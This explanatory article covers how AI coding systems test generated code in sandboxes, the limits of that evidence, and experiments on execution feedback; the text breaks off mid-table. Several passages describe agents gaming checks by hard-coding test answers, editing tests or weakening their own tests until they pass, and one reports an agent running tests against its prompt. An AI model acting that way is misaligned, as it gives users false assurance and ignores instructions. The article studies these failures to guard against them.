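# Checking AI-generated code by running it in a sandbox, and where sandbox and production differ

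## Running generated code before returning it

The large language models behind chatbots and programming assistants can write code that looks correct but crashes or computes the wrong thing. Many products therefore run the code in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other systems, before showing it to the user. If the results show a problem, the model repairs the code or discards it. But the user needs code that works in *production*, the live system with its real users, data, services and load, and a sandbox run can provide anything from very good evidence of that to almost none.

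### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a function that totals invoices by month. The model writes this:

```python
def monthly_totals(invoices):
    totals = {}
    for inv in invoices:
        month = inv["date"].month
        totals[month] = totals.get(month, 0) + inv["amount"]
    return totals
```

The system starts a fresh sandbox, copies in the function and a file of tests, and runs the tests. One test supplies two invoices, €100 from 10 January 2025 and €50 from 12 January 2026, and requires a separate total for each month. The test fails because the function groups invoices by `.month`, which gives the number of the month without the year, so it returns a single total of 150 for month 1. The model reads the failure message, which shows the required and actual results, and changes one line so that the keys become "2025-01" and "2026-01". The system then reruns all the tests,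 since a repair can break code that worked before. They pass, and the system returns the second version to the user.

The *oracle* is whatever determines whether a run's behaviour was correct. Here it is the test's assertion, a line that compares the function's answer with the two correct totals. Without it, the first version would have reached the user, because it ran to the end without raising an error.

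The repair depends on *execution feedback*, which means the output, errors and test results that a model receives after its code runs. In Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool*, the feedback from a command includes its normal output, its error messages and a return code, which is zero for success and nonzero for failure. Google's Gemini models can also write and run Python, and can regenerate their code up to five times after an error, according to Google's *Code execution*.

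A *coding agent*, an AI model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps, follows a looser version of this loop. According to *Cloud environments*, OpenAI's guide to its agent Codex, OpenAI first prepares an environment with the user's repository (the project's files and their history). The agent runs terminal commands in a loop, writes code, runs tests and tries to check its work, then presents an answer with a diff, a listing of the lines it changed. Users can specify test commands in an instruction file, but the agent largely chooses any other checks itself.

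Systems differ in when they stop retrying and in what they keep from one attempt to the next. The traffic-analysis system in *NetAgent* (2026) runs each step in a new sandbox and destroys it afterwards. If a step fails, the model diagnoses the cause, rewrites the snippet and reruns it in another new sandbox with the same inputs, so a half-written file from the failed attempt cannot affect the next one. Reprodgen, the tool in *From Discussion to Execution* (2026), turns programmers' questions and answers into runnable examples of buggy and corrected code. It keeps generating code until a program runs or it reaches a retry limit. After this loop ends, a second model judges whether the program behaves as the original post described. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026), which describes a research assistant that a laboratory can host on its own machines, allows three attempts and stops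 sooner if the same error recurs, on the reasoning that an identical error means the model is stuck.

### Containing harm and producing evidence

The sandbox in the invoice example does two jobs. The older job is to contain harm. Security engineers were isolating untrusted programs long before language models wrote any. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the first Codex model, describes a sandbox meant to prevent generated programs from altering the host machine, persisting on it, accessing sensitive resources or sending data out.

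OpenAI's team did not think an ordinary container was secure enough. A *container* packages a file system and dependencies (the outside libraries that the code needs) and runs in isolation, but it shares the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A malicious container could therefore compromise the host. The team added gVisor, software that separates the container from the host's resources by imitating them, and firewall rules that blocked nearly all network traffic. A virtual machine provides more isolation because it imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. InfoQ (2025) reported that the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages.

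The second job is to produce evidence that the code works. OpenAI's 2025 safety documentation for Codex covers both jobs. According to that documentation, each agent gets its own offline container, where it runs tests, linters (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns) and type checkers, and it cites terminal logs so that the user can verify what it did.

These two jobs conflict. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a cloud container that can use the network while it installs dependencies, then goes offline by default. OpenAI also removes any configured passwords and access keys before the agent starts. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that an invoice function that fetches its data from a billing service cannot log in to that service during the check. A *fidelity gap* is any difference between sandbox and production that can change whether the code works, and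 security precautions create quite a few of them.

Developers replace the missing services with stand-ins. A *mock* returns fixed answers, so a mock billing service might return the same three invoices whatever the function requests. An *emulator* follows the real service's published interface and keeps state, so an invoice created in one call appears in the next. If the real service returns long lists one page at a time and the function reads only the first page, a mock with three invoices won't expose the mistake, but an emulator that supports paging can.

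### Levels of check

People can mean quite different things when they say that an assistant "tested" its code. The levels below go from the least demanding check to the most demanding, using the example of an invoice function that reads from a billing service.

| Level | What success shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | The text is valid code in its language | Whether the names and types in it fit together |
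| Compiles | In a language with a type-checking compiler, names and types fit | Whether it crashes, and what it computes |
| Runs | It finishes without an error on some input | Whether the totals are right |
| Passes tests | The totals are right for the tested invoices | Every other invoice, and mistakes in the tests |
| Passes against real services | It copes with the billing service's actual replies that day | Heavy load, rare data, later changes, and whether the user wanted this |

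Munin, the system that Fischer and colleagues built, labels each result *executed*, *compiled* or *linted* to show how the code was checked. It executes Python, compiles C++ without running it, and only parses and lints R. The surrounding software sets the level by language instead of leaving the choice to the model, because a model that decides whether to run its own code has an incentive to skip the run. Without the label, a user who receives R code could not tell that it had never run. The lower levels are worth very little for plots, since a script that selects the wrong column or mislabels an axis will lint cleanly.

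Fischer and colleagues are just as careful about their top label. They write that executing code shows that it runs without error, but "it does not verify that the result is correct". A script can run cleanly and still apply the wrong formula or misread a unit. Munin therefore returns the finished figure with the code so that the user might notice an upside-down trend, which is much easier to spot than a wrong number in text.

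Several studies have measured how much code passes one level of checking but fails the next. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write programs for industrial controllers, which read their inputs, compute and update their outputs in short, repeated cycles called scans. Of 9,632 programs, 83.99% compiled, but only 72.07% matched a known correct program's outputs after every scan. The gap remained for stronger models. When GPT-5.5 wrote programs directly from the requirements, 96.68% compiled and 84.39% behaved correctly.

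Of 6,020 programs from five of the models, 8.65% failed to build, 12.39% ran to the end with wrong outputs, and 0.03%, about two programs, failed at deployment or during the run. For this kind of code, checking that a compiled program ran without failing caught almost nothing more, and the remaining faults were found only by comparing the outputs with correct ones. Python code probably crashes more often, so these proportions should not carry over to it directly.

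Even that comparison could miss errors, depending on which scans it covered. One program compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs in scans 12 and 13, then ended with the right values because a reset had cleared the error. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of 157 such behavioural failures.

Code that sets up cloud servers shows a similar drop at a higher level of checking. Terraform, a widely used tool for this, has a `validate` command that checks whether a configuration is well formed and a `plan` command that computes what it would change. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the best record on `validate`, passing 85.3% of 510 attempts, but only 73.1% of its valid configurations passed `plan`. The much weaker CodeLlama 13B produced just 132 valid configurations, but 124 of them passed `plan`, perhaps because only its simplest ones had passed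 `validate`. A model's score on `validate` was therefore a poor guide to its score on `plan`.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, checked each generated template's format, then checked it against the rules of Amazon's cloud, then deployed it to the real service. They fed any errors back to the model. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed on deployment. With up to 25 rounds of feedback, some of it from humans, every model got more than 90% of its tasks to deploy. But only 25.2% of templates matched what the user had asked for. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably do better on every count. Even so, a successful deployment shows only that Amazon's cloud can build the template, not that the template does what the user wanted.

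A patch can also pass a project's test suite and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three older models real changes from open-source projects to implement, with one attempt each and no repair loop. They then ran the projects' own tests and inspected every patch by hand. On FFmpeg, a large audio and video library, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test suites that could run, but the inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct. Some of the 75 had no suite to run, but even if all 10 correct patches were among the 56 that passed, at least 46 passed and were wrong. This happens because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the suite checks that everything else still works but doesn't check the fix.

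A model can write the missing tests, but those tests can also be faulty. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 90.0% of model-written unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) compiled and 80.3% ran successfully. A test that runs may still check for the wrong answer. If the model in the invoice example had taken "by month" to mean the month number, its own test would have checked for 150 for January, and the faulty function would have passed.

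Writing tests and code in separate sessions does not fully solve this problem. Chen and colleagues did so in the controller study and still warned that the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Munin's designers worried that an agent that writes its own tests will tend to weaken them until they pass, so their repair loop uses only tests taken from the specification or from a separate generation step.

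### From single functions to whole repositories

Scoring generated code by running it became standard practice in 2021. Before that, researchers had mostly compared the text of a model's code with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. The 2021 OpenAI paper by Chen and colleagues instead ran the code on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them in one try. *SWE-bench* (2023) applied the method to real projects, using 2,294 tasks filtered from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Each task has at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it. The benchmark treats that fix, called the *reference patch*, as the correct solution. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a model's patch counts only if it passes the tests that reveal the issue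 and the existing tests still pass. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later versions for other languages, visual interfaces and new features. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) dropped a curated version that the company had released in 2024, citing growing contamination, meaning that benchmark material had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

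### How a pass can mislead

With scores like these, most of the code that users receive from such agents will have passed some check. Some of it will be a *false pass*, faulty code that the sandbox run accepts. This has three main causes. First, the oracle may be weak. If no test includes a refund, an invoice function that adds refunds to the total instead of subtracting them can pass. Second, the agent may have gamed the oracle, for instance by hard-coding the required totals for the two test invoices or by editing the test. Third, the environment may differ. The test invoices carry proper date values, so if the live billing service sends dates as plain text, the repaired function will crash on the first real invoice. Environment differences can also cause a *false alarm*, sound code that the sandbox run rejects. For example, a correct function that looks up exchange rates online will fail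 in an offline container.

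## What a passing run can and cannot prove

Even with a correct oracle, an honest agent and an exact copy of production, a passing run covers only the inputs that someone tried. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

The line sums up an argument Dijkstra (1970) made in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its owners needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones would come up. They could only test a sample, and a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases.

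Taken literally, the dictum is a little too strong. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne points out that testers can try every input if there are few enough of them, and that a test does prove the absence of bugs for the input it covers. A function that turns a month number into a month name has twelve valid inputs, so twelve tests can show that it handles all of them correctly, but the invoice function has too many possible inputs to test this way.

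"Input" must also include more than the invoices. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts configuration, platform settings, database contents and resource limits among a program's test inputs. The same invoices under a different time-zone setting are a new input, since an invoice issued near midnight on 31 January may move into February.

### The oracle problem

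Researchers call the difficulty of finding a good oracle the *oracle problem*, and Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on it and related topics. They call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle produces false passes. An oracle is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete one produces false alarms. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, but nobody can know this ground truth except in trivial cases.

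The survey sorts oracles by where they come from. A tester may have a formal specification, may derive an oracle from something else (such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs), may rely on obvious faults such as crashes, or may have to ask a person. The first version of the invoice function, which merged January 2025 with January 2026, would pass several of these checks. It doesn't crash, and its monthly totals add up to the sum of all the invoices (100 plus 50 is 150), as a tester might sensibly require. To reject the function, the oracle has to include the user's requirement that the years be kept apart.

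Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Generated tests can also lead to the wrong decision when the model has misread the request.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose, for now, that the oracle is perfect and that the tester draws inputs at random from the same mix that the code will meet in production. If the code fails on a fraction *p* of those inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

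(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. Code that fails more often than that would pass all 1,000 runs less than 5% of the time.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for *n* above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. For smaller *n* the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is still high. HumanEval has about eight tests per problem, and eight clean runs would leave an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate.

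HumanEval's tests are not random draws. A good tester picks awkward cases on purpose, and eight of those may well reveal more than eight random ones, but the formula doesn't apply to them and nothing equally simple replaces it. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the code always does the same thing with the same input, running one invoice list 1,000 times counts as one test. A thousand lists that a model generated from one prompt may not count for much more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can drop this assumption by including doubts about independence in the calculation and deriving a cautious limit from it.

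A Bayesian estimate of the failure rate starts from a *prior*, which is what the assessor believed about the rate before testing. The choice of prior matters even when the assessor claims to know nothing. After 1,000 clean runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, while another standard "uninformative" choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.19%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever one does know, and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a new function has 100 clean runs, which gives a limit of 3%, and the old one is known to fail 2% of the time. A team that treats 3% as the new function's failure rate will keep the old function, though the new one is probably better.

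### Failure rates too low to test

A failure rate limit of 0.3% may be fine for a script that someone runs once, but a service that handles ten million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day within that limit.

Some software has to be far more reliable than any feasible amount of testing can show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once shortens the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

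Repairing the bugs that testing finds improves a program, but reaching the aviation target this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.077% over six recorded stages. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the aviation target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the trend reaches after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those 23 bugs would alone take about 340,000 years of testing. Nearly all of the testing time goes into the last few bugs because they so rarely cause failures.

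This argument doesn't apply to all software. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean runs, which one machine can finish in three and a half days if each run takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system with only one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of accelerated testing. For most of what coding assistants write, I expect a lack of good oracles and realistic inputs to limit testing before machine time does.

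### From the sandbox to production

A sandbox's inputs usually differ from the production mix, and the sandbox usually handles some of them differently than production would. The analysis so far has assumed that neither difference exists. A short derivation gives an upper bound on their effect.

Take any production input on which the code fails, and imagine sending the same input through the sandbox. The code might pass there. Call the share of production inputs that pass in the sandbox but fail in production the *disagreement*. Otherwise the code fails in the sandbox too, so the input belongs to the set of inputs that fail there. The sandbox tests draw from that set at the sandbox failure rate. Production may draw from it more often, but only by so much. Let the *distance* between the two mixes be the largest gap, over every possible set of inputs, between how often production draws from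 the set and how often the tests do. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) Then:

production failure rate ≤ sandbox failure rate + distance + disagreement

The invoice function has passed all 1,000 of its sandbox runs, so its failure rate in the sandbox is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Refunds make up 5% of live inputs and none of the test inputs, and the two mixes are otherwise the same, so the distance between them is 5%. The live billing service replies too slowly to 1% of requests, which makes the function fail, while the mock in the sandbox always replies at once, so production and the sandbox disagree on 1% of requests. Adding the three figures, the production failure rate could be as high as 6.3%.

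| Clean sandbox runs | Limit on the sandbox rate | Limit on the production rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 6.0003% |

More runs reduce only the sandbox rate, so they can't bring the limit below 6%. After about a thousand runs, the developer would do better to add refunds to the tests or make the mock sometimes reply slowly.

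A weak test oracle (the check that decides whether a run passes) also counts as disagreement between sandbox and production. If the only check is that the function doesn't crash, the version that merges years will pass every sandbox run but give wrong results for every live request that spans the same month of two years, which could easily be most requests. Developers rarely know in advance how often sandbox and production will disagree, though several teams have measured part of this by running the same code against imitated and real services.

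Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for classifiers in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their bound applies to cases such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on another's. Their distance is twice the one above, so their bound for the invoice function would be 11.3%. They also point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without knowing something about the distributions, and that the bound is often much too high because the distance counts every difference between the mixes, including those that cause no errors. If the invoice function treats refunds correctly, for example, the missing refunds do no harm and the true failure rate may be nearer 1%.

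For classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues replace the distance with one they can estimate by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. A team with logs of live requests could try the same with its test inputs. If the classifier separates them easily, the tests are unrealistic in some way, and the team may be able to see how. If it can't, that is weaker evidence that the tests are realistic, since the classifier may have missed a rare kind of invoice that crashes the function.

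When reliability engineers can sort inputs into classes, they can use a more direct method, which is to test each class in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. Those proportions may be wrong. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derive a cautious limit on the probability of failure for a system whose mix of inputs in operation differs from the mix used in testing.

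### Choosing code because it passed

The 3/*n* rule applies to a program chosen without using the test results. A system that generates programs until one passes uses the results to choose one, so how far to trust the passing program depends on what share of the generated programs were wrong.

Suppose the tests accept all correct code and 30% of wrong code. A model makes 100 attempts at a task, and 60 are correct. Those 60 pass, along with 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 60 of the 72 passing programs (83%) are correct. On a harder task, only 10 of 100 attempts are correct. Those 10 pass, along with 27 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 10 of the 37 passing programs (27%) are correct. A pass is much weaker evidence of correctness on the harder task, even though the tests are equally strict.

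The difference affects whether to return code that passed. At 83%, returning it is worthwhile as long as a false pass does less than five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. At 27%, the harm must be less than about two fifths of the benefit. Even 83% is low for one component of a larger program. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like *p*ᴺ. If errors are independent, ten functions that each have an 83% chance of being correct would all be correct about 16% of the time.

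In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often code that passes its tests is still wrong, using models that are now old. They accepted or rejected each attempt using the HumanEval benchmark's own tests, then checked the accepted code with HumanEval+, a version with many more tests. More of the accepted code was wrong when it came from weaker models. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too much of their accepted code was wrong.

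The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, even though each fresh attempt is as good as the last. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by the mix of tasks: models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a pass is less trustworthy. The numbers above show the same effect for a set of 200 tasks, half with a 60% success rate and half with 10%. One attempt at each gives 109 passes, of which 70 (64%) are correct. If the system keeps trying until every task has a pass, about 110 of the 200 (55%) are correct. Users get 40 more correct programs and 51 more wrong ones.

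Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues treated a false pass as four times as bad as a correct answer is good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computing. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would presumably shrink it. It also varied a lot between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

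### Repairing against the same tests

When a model repairs code, unlike in a fresh attempt, it has seen which test failed and what answer the test required. This helps it find the bug, but also makes it easier to pass the test without fixing the bug, for example by separating the years only when they are 2025 and 2026, the two years in the test. If a model writes wrong code without seeing the tests, that code can pass them only by luck.

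On the easier task, 72 programs passed, of which 60 were correct, and the 28 that failed were all wrong. If the model repairs the failed programs until 20 more pass, and half of those 20 are correct, then 70 of the 92 passing programs are correct. The system has produced more correct code, but the share of passing programs that are correct has fallen from 83% to 76%. Repair makes a pass less trustworthy whenever the repaired programs that pass are correct less often than those that passed at the first attempt. On the harder task, only 27% of first-attempt passes were correct, so repair could quite easily raise the share there. Stroebl and colleagues tested only fresh attempts, so their experiments don't settle how often repair raises the share in practice.

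Repair also invalidates the 3/*n* rule for the tests that guided it. If a model hard-coded the answers to 1,000 tests, its code would pass them all but could fail on everything else. The remedy is to hold some tests back, never show their results to the model, and run them once on the final version. The rule still applies to these tests. But if one fails and the model uses the failure message for another repair, that test has also guided the code, and the next version needs new held-back tests.

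### Formal proof as an alternative

In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra argued that a demonstration of correctness should depend only on the program's text, because nobody can try enough inputs. Languages such as Dafny now make this practical for small programs. The programmer writes a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of the result, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. For the invoice function, the postcondition might be that each total equals the sum of the invoices dated in that month of that year. Language models can write the code, the postcondition and hints for the proof.

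A successful proof guarantees only the statement it proves, so its value depends on what that statement is. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a prompt from an earlier study to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the HumanEval problems, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For most of the accepted programs, the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program was well formed and would finish, which are useful to know but have little to do with whether it solves the problem.

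The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, so the model was largely following it. As Vempaty and colleagues stress, a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, but at most 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. Of all attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's tests and 77.4% passed the larger HumanEval+ set, but neither figure could be inferred from the 99.1% acceptance rate.

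A postcondition can be too weak. For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this specification, and the verifier accepts the proof.

Vempaty and colleagues built their system, VCG, to reject any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On a set of simple tasks in Rust, 1,080 programs were fully verified under this rule, but 11.48% of them still failed hidden tests. On a set of competition problems, 14.82% of 1,545 verified programs failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, and the study doesn't separate the causes, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. One way to find weak specifications is to turn the postcondition into a runnable check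 and try it on outputs known to be right or wrong. This works, but it again relies on a sample of outputs and an oracle to judge them.

Proof removes much of the uncertainty when the specification is right. It covers every permitted input, so the sandbox failure rate and the distance between input mixes both drop out of the transfer bound, but the disagreement remains. Dijkstra warned in 1970 that anyone who proves a program correct for a perfect machine should not be surprised when it goes wrong on an imperfect one. He advised stating which properties of the machine the proof relies on. He had learned this from his own mistake, when his team made a compiler treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* that *a* = *c*, and the team soon reversed the decision. A proof of the invoice function would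 cover refunds, but the 1% of requests that get a slow reply from the billing service would still fail unless the specification included slow replies.

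## Experiments on whether running code improves the answer

A system that runs its code usually also makes more attempts and uses more computing, and either could explain a better result. To separate these effects, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gives competing methods the same number of candidates and compares real execution feedback with a placebo that keeps the repeated rounds but leaves out the details of what the code did. Most of the experiments below have looser controls.

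### Early systems

*CodeT* (2022) used execution to choose among programs. A language model writes many solutions to a problem and, separately, many tests. According to *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), the system then runs every solution on every test, groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, and ranks the groups by how many tests they pass and how many solutions they contain. It takes its answer from the top group. This raised scores on several benchmarks, because correct programs agree with each other while wrong ones often fail in different ways. The method fails when a mistake is common. For example, if most of the solutions and most of the tests misread "by month" in the same way, the system chooses the invoice function that merges years.

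*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) had a model repair its program by examining what happened when it ran, explaining the code in plain language and rewriting it. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on two tasks that had unit tests, but only by 2–3% on a database-query task that had none. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison only weakly suggests that the tests caused the larger gains.

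### Replacing an imagined run with a real one

Some systems ask the model to trace its code without running it and predict the result. CodeSIM (2025) does this to check its plan and again when it debugs. The model may predict the output the code was meant to produce instead of the one it would actually produce. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) replaced part of this tracing with real runs.

In their system, the model first lists inputs that might break a simple solution, then writes a plan and the code. It traces the code without running it as a quick first filter. The same model then writes a script that tries to break the code by calling the function with an awkward input and asserting something about the result. A sandbox runs the script with a five-second limit and no network. If the script fails, the model repairs the code, and every later version must pass that script too. This phase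 ends when the code passes a new script, or after three rounds.

SolidCoder has these scripts check properties of the output, for example that a sorted list has the same length as the original, so the model doesn't have to predict exact outputs. CodeSIM had tried using predicted outputs, keeping only the test cases that appeared in two separate responses, and performance fell by 9.3 points. Properties are easier to get right, but they can be weak. For example, the faulty invoice function satisfies the property that the monthly totals add up to the sum of all invoices.

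With GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved 77.0% of 165 competition problems from the CodeContests benchmark, seven more problems than CodeSIM, which solved 72.7%. With two newer models, SolidCoder led by 4.2 and 3.0 percentage points. On HumanEval, where CodeSIM already scored above 95%, SolidCoder's gain was at most 0.6 points with any model.

Lee and Huang then removed one part at a time, using GPT-4o on CodeContests:

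| Version | Problems solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.0% | |
| Later versions need not pass earlier failed scripts | 70.3% | −6.7 |
| Imagined runs in place of real ones | 69.1% | −7.9 |
| Real runs, but only crashes count as failures | 65.4% | −11.6 |
| No hand trace as a first filter | 64.0% | −13.0 |
| No list of awkward inputs before planning | 53.3% | −23.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.4% | −34.6 |

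The system solved 13 fewer problems when it went back to imagined runs, and fewer still when it kept the real runs but dropped the assertions. The second result fits the finding for industrial controllers that checking only for crashes catches very few errors.

SolidCoder's parts evidently depend on each other, so removing one makes the others work less well, and these figures don't show how much real runs would add to a simpler system. The five losses add up to 62.9 points, but the full system beats GPT-4o alone by only 34.6. All five reduced versions also did worse than CodeSIM, which has neither the scripts nor the list of awkward inputs. The 4.3-point gain over CodeSIM is a better guide to what SolidCoder's additions achieve together, though SolidCoder used about 50% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

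Lee and Huang also print a complete run, which contains a false pass. The task is to say whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. GPT-4o's function sorts the list and compares neighbours. The hostile tester tried the list 1.0, NaN, 3.0, where NaN is Python's "not a number" value, and a second call to the model classified this as a fair test. The function passed, and Lee and Huang wrongly conclude that it handles NaN correctly. Python can't sort NaN properly, so the list 1.0, NaN, 1.1 stays in that order, the function never compares 1.0 with 1.1, and it misses the close pair. The real run was accurate, but the tester had picked an input that didn't expose the bug.

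### Agents that may not run the project

An agent fixing a bug in a real project can learn a lot from the bug report and the surrounding code without running anything. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what execution adds. They gave three agents the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under each of five rules, ranging from no running of project code to unlimited running, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Under the strictest rule, the prompt forbade running tests and the project's dependencies were missing.

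The rule made little difference. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 127 of the 200 tasks without running project code and 131 with unlimited runs. Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 147 without runs and 148 with them. The much weaker OpenCode, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 20 either way. None of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the prompt, so the researchers also blocked the commands on 100 of the tasks. It solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when runs were unlimited.

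Running code could still help by a few points. Lin and colleagues split the tasks into two sets of 100, and only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a five-point difference. The models may also have remembered some of the fixes, which would have given them less need to run anything. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a curated selection of older tasks whose fixes were already public. The Qwen model could therefore have seen those fixes in training, even though, as Lin and colleagues point out, its training data ends before Verified was released. The agents' patches are better evidence against simple recitation than that cutoff date, because Claude Code wrote the same patch under both rules only 24% of the time and Codex only 1%.

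*DebugRepair* (2026) found a much larger effect from a different kind of feedback. Its repair tool starts from a failing test and records intermediate values while the program runs. Without those values it repaired about a quarter fewer bugs, even though it still had information on how the test failed. In the invoice function, the failing test would show only a wrong total of 150, while the recorded values would show the second January going into the same entry as the first. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two commercial agents edited the right file over 95% of the time without running anything, and they finished 54–66% of tasks in a single edit. Execution may therefore help most when the model can't locate the fault without it.

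The agents' own checks were also poor at catching mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed whatever tests the agent chose to run, so those tests produced no feedback that could lead to a repair.

Asking agents to write more tests does not seem to fix this. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran four models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The agents changed their behaviour as requested on 37–93% of tasks, depending on the model, but the number of tasks solved changed by no more than 13 for any model, and none of the changes was significant. In the original runs, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Agents discouraged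 from writing test files could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measures the value of the new files more than the value of running code. Those files contained more print statements than assertions, so the agents were often using them to observe what the program did rather than to check whether it was correct.

### Public tests and generated tests

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared good and bad tests. A Qwen3.6 model wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and Hu repeated this with three random seeds. That gave 2,888 sets of five, or 14,440 programs. Each method then chose one program from every set. Because all the methods chose from the same programs, none could benefit from extra attempts.

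One method used the public tests, the examples that come with the problem. Another used tests that a model had generated. In two more, a model read the programs and picked one. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests.

| How the system chose | Correct | Gain (points) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the first program | 72.33% | | | |
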